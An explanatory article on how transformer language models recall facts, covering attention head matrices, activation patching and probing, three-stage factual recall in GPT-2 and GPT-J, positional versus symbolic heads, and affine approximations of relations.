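# How transformers decode relations: attention, the geometry of token representations across layers, and failures of multi-hop reasoning

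## What a token representation is and how a transformer changes it

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current large language models. It converts each piece of a text into a list of numbers, changes those lists layer by layer, and uses the last of them to predict the next piece of text. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of such networks, treats each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Much of what researchers have learned about how models recall facts is geometric. A property of a word corresponds to a direction in the space, and some relations, such as "capital of", correspond roughly to a single matrix. Researchers can use the same tools to study a familiar weakness of language models, which may answer two simple questions correctly but still get the question that combines them wrong.

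### From text to numbers and back

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The Dolma 3 tokenizer, used in the experiments of *The COUNT* (2026), has 100,278. An embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. That row is the token's starting vector, an ordered list of numbers whose length is the model's width. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, reports a width of 4,096 and 32 layers for the smaller model, and a width of 5,120 and 64 layers for the larger.

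The vector that a model holds for one token position after a given layer is the token representation, or hidden state. Layers do not replace this vector. They add to it, and the running total at a position is the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update at position i in two steps:

m = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

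new xᵢ = m + MLP(m)

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. (The next section explains the query, key and value matrices, which determine the weights and the content.) The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies m by a first matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common reading of this as a kind of lookup, in which each column of the first matrix detects a pattern in m and a match adds the corresponding row of the second matrix to the stream. This reading is part of why many researchers think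 MLP layers store facts.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because each head and MLP layer adds its output to the vector, the final vector is the sum of the starting embedding and all those outputs. The score for "Tokyo" can be split into the same terms, which show how much each component contributed to it directly.

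Normalization, which transformers use to keep training stable, complicates this bookkeeping. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. This keeps a vector's direction but discards its length, so (3, 1) and (6, 2) come out identical. Most models normalize the inputs to the attention and MLP parts, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a switch to normalizing their outputs, which Olmo 3 kept. The division makes normalization nonlinear, but many analyses simplify it by holding the divisor fixed, which reduces normalization to multiplying by a matrix and adding an offset.

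Not all transformers still update the residual stream by plain addition. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a model whose residual stream is several times wider than usual, made up of parallel streams that learned matrices mix at each layer. *GHC* (2026), a paper on the same family of designs, still calls ordinary residual connections the backbone of modern language models. The older models that dominate research on factual recall, such as GPT-2 and Llama, also use them.

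### Directions, maps and Jacobians

For example, in two dimensions, the vector h = (3, 1) and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) have the dot product 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A direction here is a vector of length 1, so the dot product measures how far h extends along u. The projection of h onto u is 2.6 times u, or (1.56, 2.08). Subtracting it from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no extent along u. Researchers use this subtraction to remove one direction from a representation without changing the rest.

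A linear map multiplies a vector by a matrix. For example, the matrix J with rows (6, 0) and (1, 3) maps h = (3, 1) to (6×3 + 0×1, 1×3 + 3×1) = (18, 6). An affine map also adds a fixed offset. If the offset is (−9, −3), the result is (18 − 9, 6 − 3) = (9, 3).

The numbers come from a curved function, f(x, y) = (x², xy), which also sends (3, 1) to (9, 3). The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its first derivatives, and it describes how a small change in the input changes the output. For f, its rows are (2x, 0) and (y, x), which at (3, 1) are the rows of J. If x rises by 0.1 from that point, J gives a change of (0.6, 0.1), and the true change is (0.61, 0.1). If x rises by 2, J gives (12, 2), but the true change is (16, 2). The affine map above therefore approximates f well only near (3, 1).

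The layers of a transformer also form a curved function, but a much larger one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from the AI company Anthropic, uses the Jacobian that links the vector at one layer and position to the final-layer vector at the same or a later position. For vectors of width 4,096, this matrix has almost 17 million entries. It also describes small changes well, but it is not guaranteed to describe large ones, such as the difference between one country and another.

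### Two hypotheses about features

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features, such as "this text is about a dog", as directions in the space of their vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all features, from a weak form, which covers only some. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent as points on a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that fails the test can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that any such claim should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. Each claim can then be tested separately, and the result for "capital of" may differ from the result for "chief executive of".

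According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with value 1, the dot product is 1 with its own direction and −½ with each of the other two. A nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero then removes the error. If all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel, and the result looks the same as if no feature were active. Superposition therefore works as long as few features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that under this condition the number of features a layer can store and recover through simple dot products may grow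 exponentially with its width. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions, as evidence that real models use this capacity. Shi and colleagues warn, however, that extraction methods can split one feature into several.

When feature vectors overlap, the best vector for reading a feature can differ from the vector along which the model writes it. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose a model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), and a text contains two units of cat and one of happy. The sum is (3, 1). Its dot product with the cat vector is 3, which is too high because the happy vector adds 1. Its dot product with (1, −1), which is at a right angle to the happy vector, is exactly 2. Finding the best vector for reading a feature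 therefore does not automatically reveal the vector the model uses to write it.

### Facts, and a question that needs two of them

Research on factual recall describes a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, as in (Japan, capital, Tokyo). A prompt such as "The capital of Japan is" supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to give the object the highest score.

Completing the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is" takes two facts, (sushi, country of origin, Japan) and (Japan, capital, Tokyo), so it is a two-hop question. Japan links the two facts but does not appear in the prompt. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of unstated link a bridge entity. In the paper's example, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

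A model that first writes "Sushi comes from Japan" turns the bridge entity, Japan, into a token that later positions can attend to. In latent reasoning, the harder case, the model has to produce "Tokyo" directly, in one pass through its layers. The vector at "sushi" starts as a plain embedding, and the vector at "is" has to end up as one for which the unembedding matrix ranks "Tokyo" first. Information can flow from "sushi" to "is" but not back, because attention covers only the current and earlier positions. Whether the model represents Japan along the way is an empirical question, and the evidence varies in strength.

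### Decodable, causal, normally used

Information is decodable from a vector if some procedure can recover it. The usual procedure is a linear probe, an affine map that researchers fit on many example vectors, perhaps those at "sushi", "pizza" and "tacos", to output the country. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may still answer incorrectly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a model had picked the wrong candidate answer, a probe on the final-layer vectors still identified the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, or 37 times chance.

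Information is causal if changing it changes the output. The standard test is activation patching, which replaces a vector inside a running model with a vector from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The same procedure works for "The capital of the country where pizza originated is" and the matching prompt about sushi. We run the model on the pizza prompt and save the vector at "pizza" after some layer. We then run it on the sushi prompt, replace the vector at "sushi" after the same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish. We compare the scores of "Rome" and "Tokyo", then repeat for other layers and positions. If "Rome" overtakes "Tokyo", the saved vector carried information that differs between the prompts and affects the answer. The test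 cannot detect information the prompts share, so this pair cannot locate the components that handle "capital", which appears in both.

Copying an activation from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. Restoring component A alone does nothing if the answer also needs component B, and breaking A alone does nothing if B is enough to produce the answer. Real models contain backup heads that take over in this way when another head is broken, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they compensated for about 70 percent of the loss.

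For the sushi question, the most important claim is that the model uses the information to produce its answer in an ordinary run, without intervention. Decodability does not establish this. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets. A probe could estimate the nesting depth (its correlation with the true depth was 0.67 on the harder versions of the task), yet deleting the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. These are tiny models on an artificial task. The opposite mismatch also occurs. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer vectors that changed the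 count when patched, although probes recovered little of it from them.

Patching comes closer than probing to testing what the model normally uses, but its results can still mislead. A whole vector from the pizza run carries everything it encodes about pizza, possibly including "Rome" itself, so a changed answer does not show that the information about Italy caused the change. Researchers therefore often patch only part of the vector. However, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that common interventions produce vectors unlike any that the model produces by itself. In its simplest example, the natural vectors fill a disc of radius r. A patch that combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the center and therefore outside the disc. Such a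 difference sometimes has no effect on later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that is normally inactive, so that the model gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) built a small network in which this happens. One unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and another connects to the output but normally stays constant. A patch along the sum of the two activates the second unit and changes the output just as patching the unit that really carries the information would. Even a patch with a large effect can mislead in this way. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite a published experiment on sentiment in which one learned direction scored 109.8 percent on a scale where patching the whole vector scores 100. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the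 effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In their own experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they changed the objective used to select the direction. Patching the whole vector requires no training, so it is a sensible baseline for more sophisticated patches.

Whether a model uses information in its vectors also depends on the task. In the Anthropic study, the word "Spanish" was readable from a model's vectors whenever the model processed a Spanish passage. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the vectors changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author who wrote in that language. When the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap.

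A convincing case for the sushi example would need several results together. Deleting "Japan" from an otherwise ordinary run should lower the score of "Tokyo", and replacing it with "Italy" should raise the score of "Rome". The altered vectors should resemble those the model produces without intervention, and the inserted "Italy" should not already contain "Rome".

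## How attention moves a fact from one token to another

In the prompt "The capital of Japan is", the model has to predict "Tokyo" from the vector at "is", but "Japan" appears at an earlier position. Only attention can move information from one position to the other.

### The two matrices of an attention head

An attention head multiplies the token representation at each position by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The results are three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value, whose length d is often 64 or 128. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i. A softmax turns these scores into weights, and the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

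sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

outputᵢ = W_O (Aᵢ₁ W_V x₁ + … + Aᵢᵢ W_V xᵢ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. A fourth matrix, W_O, converts the sum back to the full width of the model, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at position i. (The formulas leave out normalization and constant offsets.)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that the four matrices act as two. W_Q and W_K affect the output only through their product, the query-key matrix W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and the score is xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d. This is a bilinear form, which means that it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other stays fixed. W_O and W_V also occur only as a product, the output-value matrix W_OV = W_O W_V, so the output is

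Aᵢ₁ W_OV x₁ + … + Aᵢᵢ W_OV xᵢ

The query-key matrix determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix determines what it copies from there. In a model of width 4,096, each matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, but with d = 128 its rank is at most 128. The head's output therefore lies in a subspace of at most 128 dimensions. Many heads can share one residual stream because they can use different subspaces of it.

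In a small example, a model of width 2 has a head with d = 1, and the tokens "Japan", "capital" and "is" have the vectors (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 2). W_Q picks out the second coordinate, W_K the first and W_V the second, and W_O multiplies its input by (3, −1). The query at "is" is 2, and the keys are 2, 0 and 1, so the scores are 4, 0 and 2. Their exponentials are 54.6, 1 and 7.4, which gives weights of 0.867 for "Japan", 0.016 for "capital" and 0.117 for "is". The values are 1, 1 and 2, and their weighted sum is 1.117. The head therefore adds 1.117 × (3, −1) = (3.35, −1.12) to the vector at "is", which becomes (4.35, 0.88).

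Here W_QK has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and W_OV has the rows (0, 3) and (0, −1). Both matrices have rank 1. This head can only add a multiple of (3, −1), whatever the three input vectors are.

If the attention weights stay fixed, an attention head's output is a linear function of its input vectors. Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model, recording all its attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. In their small models, which had attention heads but no MLP layers, the scores for the next token are then linear in the input tokens, because the only nonlinear step is computing the attention weights.

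This separation limits what one head can express. The weight depends on both the source and the destination, but the copied vector depends only on the source. Suppose a head in a one-layer model attends back to "keep" to make "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The head copies the same vector from "keep" in both cases, so it also makes "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

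### Ways of analyzing a head

The simplest method is to look at the attention pattern, the table of all weights Aᵢⱼ, which shows where a head attends. But a high weight alone does not show influence. In the example, changing the vector at "Japan" from (2, 1) to (2, 0) leaves all three weights the same, because the keys depend only on the first coordinate. But the value at "Japan" falls to 0, so the head copies nothing from "Japan" even though it gives that token 87 percent of its attention. With the original vectors, "Japan" and "capital" have equal values, so moving weight from one to the other would not change the output. In a deep model, earlier heads may also have copied information about Japan to other positions, such as "capital", so a head in a late layer can get information about the country by attending to "capital".

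The length of each copied vector, the attention weight multiplied by W_OV xⱼ, is more informative than the weight alone. In the example the lengths are 2.74 for "Japan", 0.05 for "capital" and 0.74 for "is". The last token, "is", accounts for 21 percent of the total length but receives 12 percent of the attention. But length does not show what effect a vector has. A long vector may point in a direction that no later layer uses, or another head may add its opposite.

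Singular value decomposition analyzes the matrices directly, without a prompt. It splits a matrix into a sum of steps. Each step measures how far the input extends along one direction, multiplies the result by a number (the singular value), and writes it along another direction. W_OV in the example has only one step, which reads along (0, 1), multiplies by 3.16 and writes along (0.95, −0.32). A real head has up to 64 or 128 steps, and those with the largest singular values show which inputs the head amplifies most. For W_QK, the decomposition pairs each direction at the destination with the matching direction at the source.

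However, a direction with a large singular value may rarely occur in real text. Singular vectors are also always perpendicular, while features in superposition overlap, so one singular vector can blend several features. In 2022, Millidge and Black used a language model to describe the words closest to each singular vector. Elhelo and Geva object in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) that this does not show which input a head maps to which output.

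Eigenvalues can indicate whether a head copies tokens unchanged. If a matrix maps a vector to λ times itself, λ is an eigenvalue, and a positive λ means that the vector reinforces itself. Elhage and colleagues applied this test to the map from attended tokens to output scores, and classed 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads. They did not treat the test as proof, and a token can lower its own score even when every eigenvalue is positive. For example, the only eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (2, 3) is 1, but the matrix maps the first token, (1, 0), to (−1, 2), which lowers that token's score.

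Elhelo and Geva multiply a head's output-value matrix by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other, which gives a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in the row "Japan" and the column "Tokyo" estimates how much the head raises the score of "Tokyo" when it attends to "Japan". For most models, they count a head as implementing the relation "country to capital" if the capital is among the ten highest entries in the country's row for at least 15 percent of the countries. They tested 20 relations in six models.

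To check that these heads matter, Elhelo and Geva silenced up to 150 of the top-scoring heads for each relation in the Pythia 12B model. Accuracy on capitals fell from 0.97 to 0.00, while accuracy on unrelated tasks stayed at about 0.9. Silencing random heads instead lowered accuracy on capitals only to 0.95. Accuracy fell less for some other relations, such as copying a word (from 1.00 to 0.68), and often fell less in the Llama 3.1 models. The experiment shows that the model needs these heads as a group, but not how many of them it needs.

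The vocabulary table is approximate because it uses each token's starting embedding, while a head in layer 30 receives a vector that 29 layers have already changed. Elhelo and Geva therefore compared the table with the actual outputs of heads in Llama 3.1 8B on prompts such as "This is a document about England". The correlation was 0.85 for countries and capitals, but only about 0.45 for works and their locations. The method also finds few recognizable operations in early layers, and because it leaves out W_QK, it cannot show when a head will attend to "Japan".

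Blocking an attention link tests influence more directly. Researchers set the score for one pair of positions to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, and compare the model's output before and after. But the softmax redistributes the lost weight over the remaining positions. In the example, blocking the link from "is" to "Japan" raises the weight of "is" to 0.881 and that of "capital" to 0.119. Subtracting the contribution of "Japan" would have reduced the output from (3.35, −1.12) to (0.75, −0.25), but blocking the link increases it to (5.64, −1.88). The test can also miss a link that matters, because the information may have taken another route or moved in an earlier layer. Researchers therefore usually block a link in several neighboring layers at once.

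### Three stages in the recall of one fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) combined blocking with projections onto the vocabulary to follow single facts through two models, GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters). They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and kept only those that the model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J, so their account covers only successful recall.

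In the first stage, subject enrichment, early and middle layers add known attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token. Geva and colleagues multiplied this vector by the unembedding matrix after each layer and examined the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". The share of the 50 tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject reached almost 50 percent in the upper layers. When they used the average of the subject's starting embeddings instead, the share was 4 percent in GPT-2 and 12 percent in GPT-J.

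Most of the added information came from MLP layers. Deleting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's last token in GPT-2 lowered the share by about 88 percent, while deleting attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 percent. The measure is loose, because each subject had more than 1,000 eligible tokens and a word counted whether or not it stated a fact about the subject. Projection onto the vocabulary is also less accurate in early layers, which may exaggerate the rise. Neither problem explains why deleting MLP outputs had a much larger effect.

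In the second stage, information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from that token to all tokens outside the subject, in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. The largest drop in the probability of the correct answer was 35 to 45 percent. It came in earlier layers than the largest drop from blocking attention to the subject tokens, even when the subject came first in the prompt. In GPT-2, blocking attention in a single layer had no noticeable effect, which suggests that this information arrives over several layers.

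Part of the effect came from the prompt's first token rather than from the relation. Blocking the link to that token usually lowered the probability of the answer substantially, whatever the token was. When the researchers left this link open, blocking the other non-subject tokens in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J lowered the probability by less than 5 percent, compared with about 20 percent when they blocked the first token too. The peaks for both the relation and the subject were smaller but still clear.

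In the third stage, attention heads extract the answer from the enriched subject. When Geva and colleagues blocked the links from the last token to the subject in middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 percent, or by up to 40 percent if they left the link to the first token open. To see what information moved along these links, they projected each attention layer's output at the last token onto the vocabulary and counted an extraction whenever the top token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one attention layer for 68.2 percent of prompts, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. The table shows how often attention still extracted the answer when they blocked links from the last token.

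| Links blocked | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| To all subject tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| To all non-subject tokens | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| To all tokens except the last subject token and the last token of the prompt | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| To all tokens except the first | 0% | 0% |

When the last token could attend only to itself and the last subject token, attention extracted the answer about two thirds as often as normal in GPT-2, but less than half as often in GPT-J. So either the rest of the prompt also contributes, or the intervention disrupts the model in other ways.

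When Geva and colleagues projected the subject's vector onto the vocabulary before extraction, the correct answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads do more than pass on an answer that already dominates the vector. They also depend on enrichment, because giving later attention layers the subject's vector from an early layer reduced the extraction rate by up to 50 percent.

Some heads contain the relevant facts in their own matrices. In 30.2 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, at least one head's vocabulary table mapped a subject token to the answer. In GPT-2, 150 heads accounted for these cases, mostly in layers 24 to 45. One head in layer 36 maps "Japanese" to "Tokyo" and "Korean" to "Seoul", but also "Israel" to "Hebrew". Such mappings complicate the common view that MLP layers store the facts and attention only transports them. But most extractions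 showed no such mapping. In those cases, the head may have used an attribute added by enrichment, which a table based on starting embeddings cannot show.

In the formula for the head's output, the vector at the last token affects the attention weights but not what W_OV copies from the subject, which restricts how the relation can select the right attribute. If the question asks for a capital rather than a language, heads that copy capitals can give more weight to the subject, or later layers can select among several copied attributes. For a fixed relation and fixed attention weights, the heads apply the same linear map to every subject, which is one reason to expect that an affine map could approximate some relations.

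Newer models do not all enrich the subject in the same way. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They added noise to the subject's embeddings, then restored the original output of a single component at the subject's last token, a method called activation patching. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers helped most, consistent with Geva and colleagues' results. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, restoring early attention layers was especially effective. A DeepSeek model based on Qwen behaved the same way, while one based on Llama resembled Llama.

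Choe and colleagues got a different result from a second test, in which they restored a whole vector but kept the corrupted output of one component to see how much of the recovery depended on it. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, corrupting the most important attention layer removed only 8 percent of the recovery, compared with 84 percent for the most important MLP layer. They suggest that information can bypass a single attention layer. But when they deleted the outputs of five consecutive attention layers, the number of subject-related words in the model's predictions fell sharply. The combined evidence suggests that Qwen models need both early attention and early MLP layers. This may be because attention has to assemble a name from several tokens before an MLP layer can look it up. If so, deleting attention would impair recall even if all the facts were in MLP layers.

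### Why a head attends where it does

The blocking experiments show that the last token depends on the subject's vector, but not which properties of the two vectors make a head attend. A head may attend to "Japan" because it is a country or because it is the previous token. Research from 2025 and 2026 separates these explanations, starting from the fact that the attention score is bilinear in the two vectors.

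If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out this sum for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express a representation as a combination of a few feature directions from a large dictionary. In its formula, each term is the strength of one feature at the destination, times the strength of another at the source, times a fixed number that depends only on the head's weights. A few further terms come from constant offsets. For the capital question, one term might match "asks for a capital" at "is" with "country" at "Japan". In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) add such interactions to attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features contribute to a particular output. Earlier graphs took the attention pattern as given.

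The features in these sums come from a dictionary that researchers learn separately. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, instead search for the low-dimensional signals in the tokens that cause a head to attend. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, begin with a property that the researcher chooses, such as the category of a word. They collect many queries and pair each with two keys, one that matches it in this property and one that does not, while keeping everything else the same. They average the products of the query and key coordinates separately for the matching and non-matching pairs, then subtract one average from the other. Singular value decomposition of the difference gives the directions that the head uses to match the property. This method accounts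 for which vectors actually occur, unlike a decomposition of W_QK alone.

They tested it on a small head that had to find one of 16 items by two hidden properties. Swapping the directions for both properties between two keys moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swapping random directions had much less effect. The method also found the correct number of dimensions for each property when the head had enough dimensions for both. When it had too few, the properties shared dimensions and the method miscounted them. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues also found directions for word categories in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. But the method can only find properties that researchers choose to test, and the head may divide the same information into different properties.

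Position also affects how well a query matches a key. Llama, Qwen and many other models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The positions affect the dot product only through the difference between them, so the head has a different query-key matrix for each distance between tokens. Some pairs rotate faster than others. In a pair that rotates 0.8 radians per token, a query and key that match perfectly at distance 0 point in nearly opposite directions at distance 4. In a pair that rotates 0.0027 radians per token, they are still only 15 degrees apart at distance 100.

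In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) call a head's behavior on a prompt purely positional if its scores depend only on the positions of the earlier tokens, and purely symbolic if they depend only on the tokens' contents. They prove that a head can be both only if it spreads its attention evenly over the earlier tokens. Swapping the tokens at any two positions leaves each position's score unchanged if the head is positional, and each token's score unchanged if it is symbolic. If both are true, the two positions must have the same score.

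To classify heads in real models, Urrutia and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a list of 256 names, each with a favorite color, and asked for one person's color. They then swapped parts of the list and scored a head as positional if its attention stayed at the same places, or as symbolic if its attention moved with the text. Heads in early layers tended to be positional and heads in late layers symbolic. Symbolic behavior relied on slow rotations, while positional behavior relied on faster ones. The behavior also depended on where the name in the question appeared in the list. Symbolic behavior predominated when the name was at the start, and positional behavior became stronger as the name moved toward the end.

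The shift toward symbolic heads in late layers fits the three-stage account, because heads that extract an attribute have to find the subject wherever it appears in the prompt. This support is only indirect, since the colors came from the prompt rather than from the model's stored knowledge. The result also implies that we can't classify a head from one attention pattern, because both types may show the same pattern until the words change position.

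Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures the effect of position without running the model. The method splits the query-key matrix at each distance into the matrix at distance 0 and the change caused by rotation. The squared size of this change is divided by that of the matrix at distance 0, and the average of this ratio over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is called ρ. If ρ is zero, position cannot affect the head's scores at any of these distances. Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head behaved as an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74, so heads with lower ρ tended to behave more like induction heads, as one would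 expect if induction heads match content. A head with a high ρ may still ignore position on a given prompt, because ρ measures what the head could do.

Positional and symbolic heads also differ in how well they work on longer inputs. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained 12-layer models with one head per layer on two similar tasks. In one, a number specified how many positions to step back. In the other, a letter identified the earlier pair to go to. The number model developed both types of heads, while the letter model needed only symbolic heads. The letter model remained more than 90 percent accurate on inputs of up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, but the number model almost completely failed on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

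The researchers explain the difference geometrically. A positional head that uses one pair of coordinates must distinguish n positions by their angles on a circle, so neighboring positions are at most 2π/n radians apart. The gap between the best and second-best scores is then at most about 2π²/n², or 0.002 for 100 tokens. A symbolic head only has to separate the letters, and eight letters can be 45 degrees apart however long the input is. Slow rotation reduces this separation as the input grows, but with a rotation angle from the trained model, the upper limit on the score gap is still 0.13 at 100 tokens.

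Much larger models showed the same pattern. Urrutia and colleagues gave one-step versions of both tasks to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, without letting them reason in writing first. At a length of 100, all three scored below 10 percent on the number task and above 65 percent on the letter task. These tests recorded only the models' answers, so it is not certain that the same kinds of heads are responsible.

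## Approximating a relation by one linear map

For some relations, multiplying the subject's vector by a single matrix and adding an offset approximates the whole computation from that vector to the predicted object. Researchers represented relations as matrices before the transformer was invented.

### Relations as matrices

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) represents each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying a concept's vector by the matrix gives approximately the vector of the related concept. The paper's simplest example is arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 9, where 9 + 3 wraps around to 2. The vectors for the ten numbers can lie on a circle, 36 degrees apart, and "+3" is the matrix that rotates a vector by 108 degrees. The number 4 is at 144 degrees, so adding 3 moves it to 252 degrees,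 the position of 7.

Paccanaro and Hinton wanted a system to find such vectors and matrices by itself, from triplets such as (4, +3, 7). Minimizing the squared distance between the product Ra and the correct vector b does not work, because the distance is zero if every vector is zero. They instead treated Ra as a noisy version of some concept's vector and maximized the probability that this concept is the correct one:

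P(b) = exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / (sum of exp(−‖Ra − v‖²) over all concepts v)

This pulls Ra toward the correct vector and away from the others. After training on 70 of the 90 possible triplets, the system completed all 90. It also learned two family trees, with relations such as "father" and "aunt", using only three-dimensional vectors. When Paccanaro and Hinton held out 12 of the 112 family triplets, it completed those correctly too. It also named both of Colin's aunts, although its training data never mentioned that he had any.

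In that system, training shaped the vectors so that matrices would fit them. A language model is trained only to predict text, and nothing in that training requires a matrix to represent "capital of".

### Deriving the map from the model

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) searched for such matrices in GPT-J. They named their maps linear relational embeddings (LREs) after the earlier work, although the maps also include an offset, which makes them affine.

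For the prompt "The capital of Japan is", let s be the vector at "Japan" after some early or middle layer, and let o be the final-layer vector at "is". If the rest of the prompt is fixed, the remaining layers compute o as a function of s, written o = F(s). F includes every attention, MLP and normalization step in between, so it is far from linear.

Near one particular subject s₀, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates F by its value at s₀ plus the Jacobian J₀ times the distance from s₀:

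F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J₀(s − s₀) = J₀s + (F(s₀) − J₀s₀)

The right-hand side is an affine map with the matrix J₀ and the offset F(s₀) − J₀s₀. Computing it takes a single prompt and no training. It is exact for Japan, but the vector for Peru may be too far away for it to work there. Hernandez and colleagues therefore computed the matrix and the offset for eight subjects and averaged them:

W = average of Jᵢ

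b = average of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

For each of the eight facts, the prompt starts with the other seven as examples, which makes the model more likely to continue with the capital than with another plausible word. The averages are unbiased estimates if the errors of the affine approximation, and the slopes of those errors, cancel out across subjects. For most relations, results stopped improving much after about five examples.

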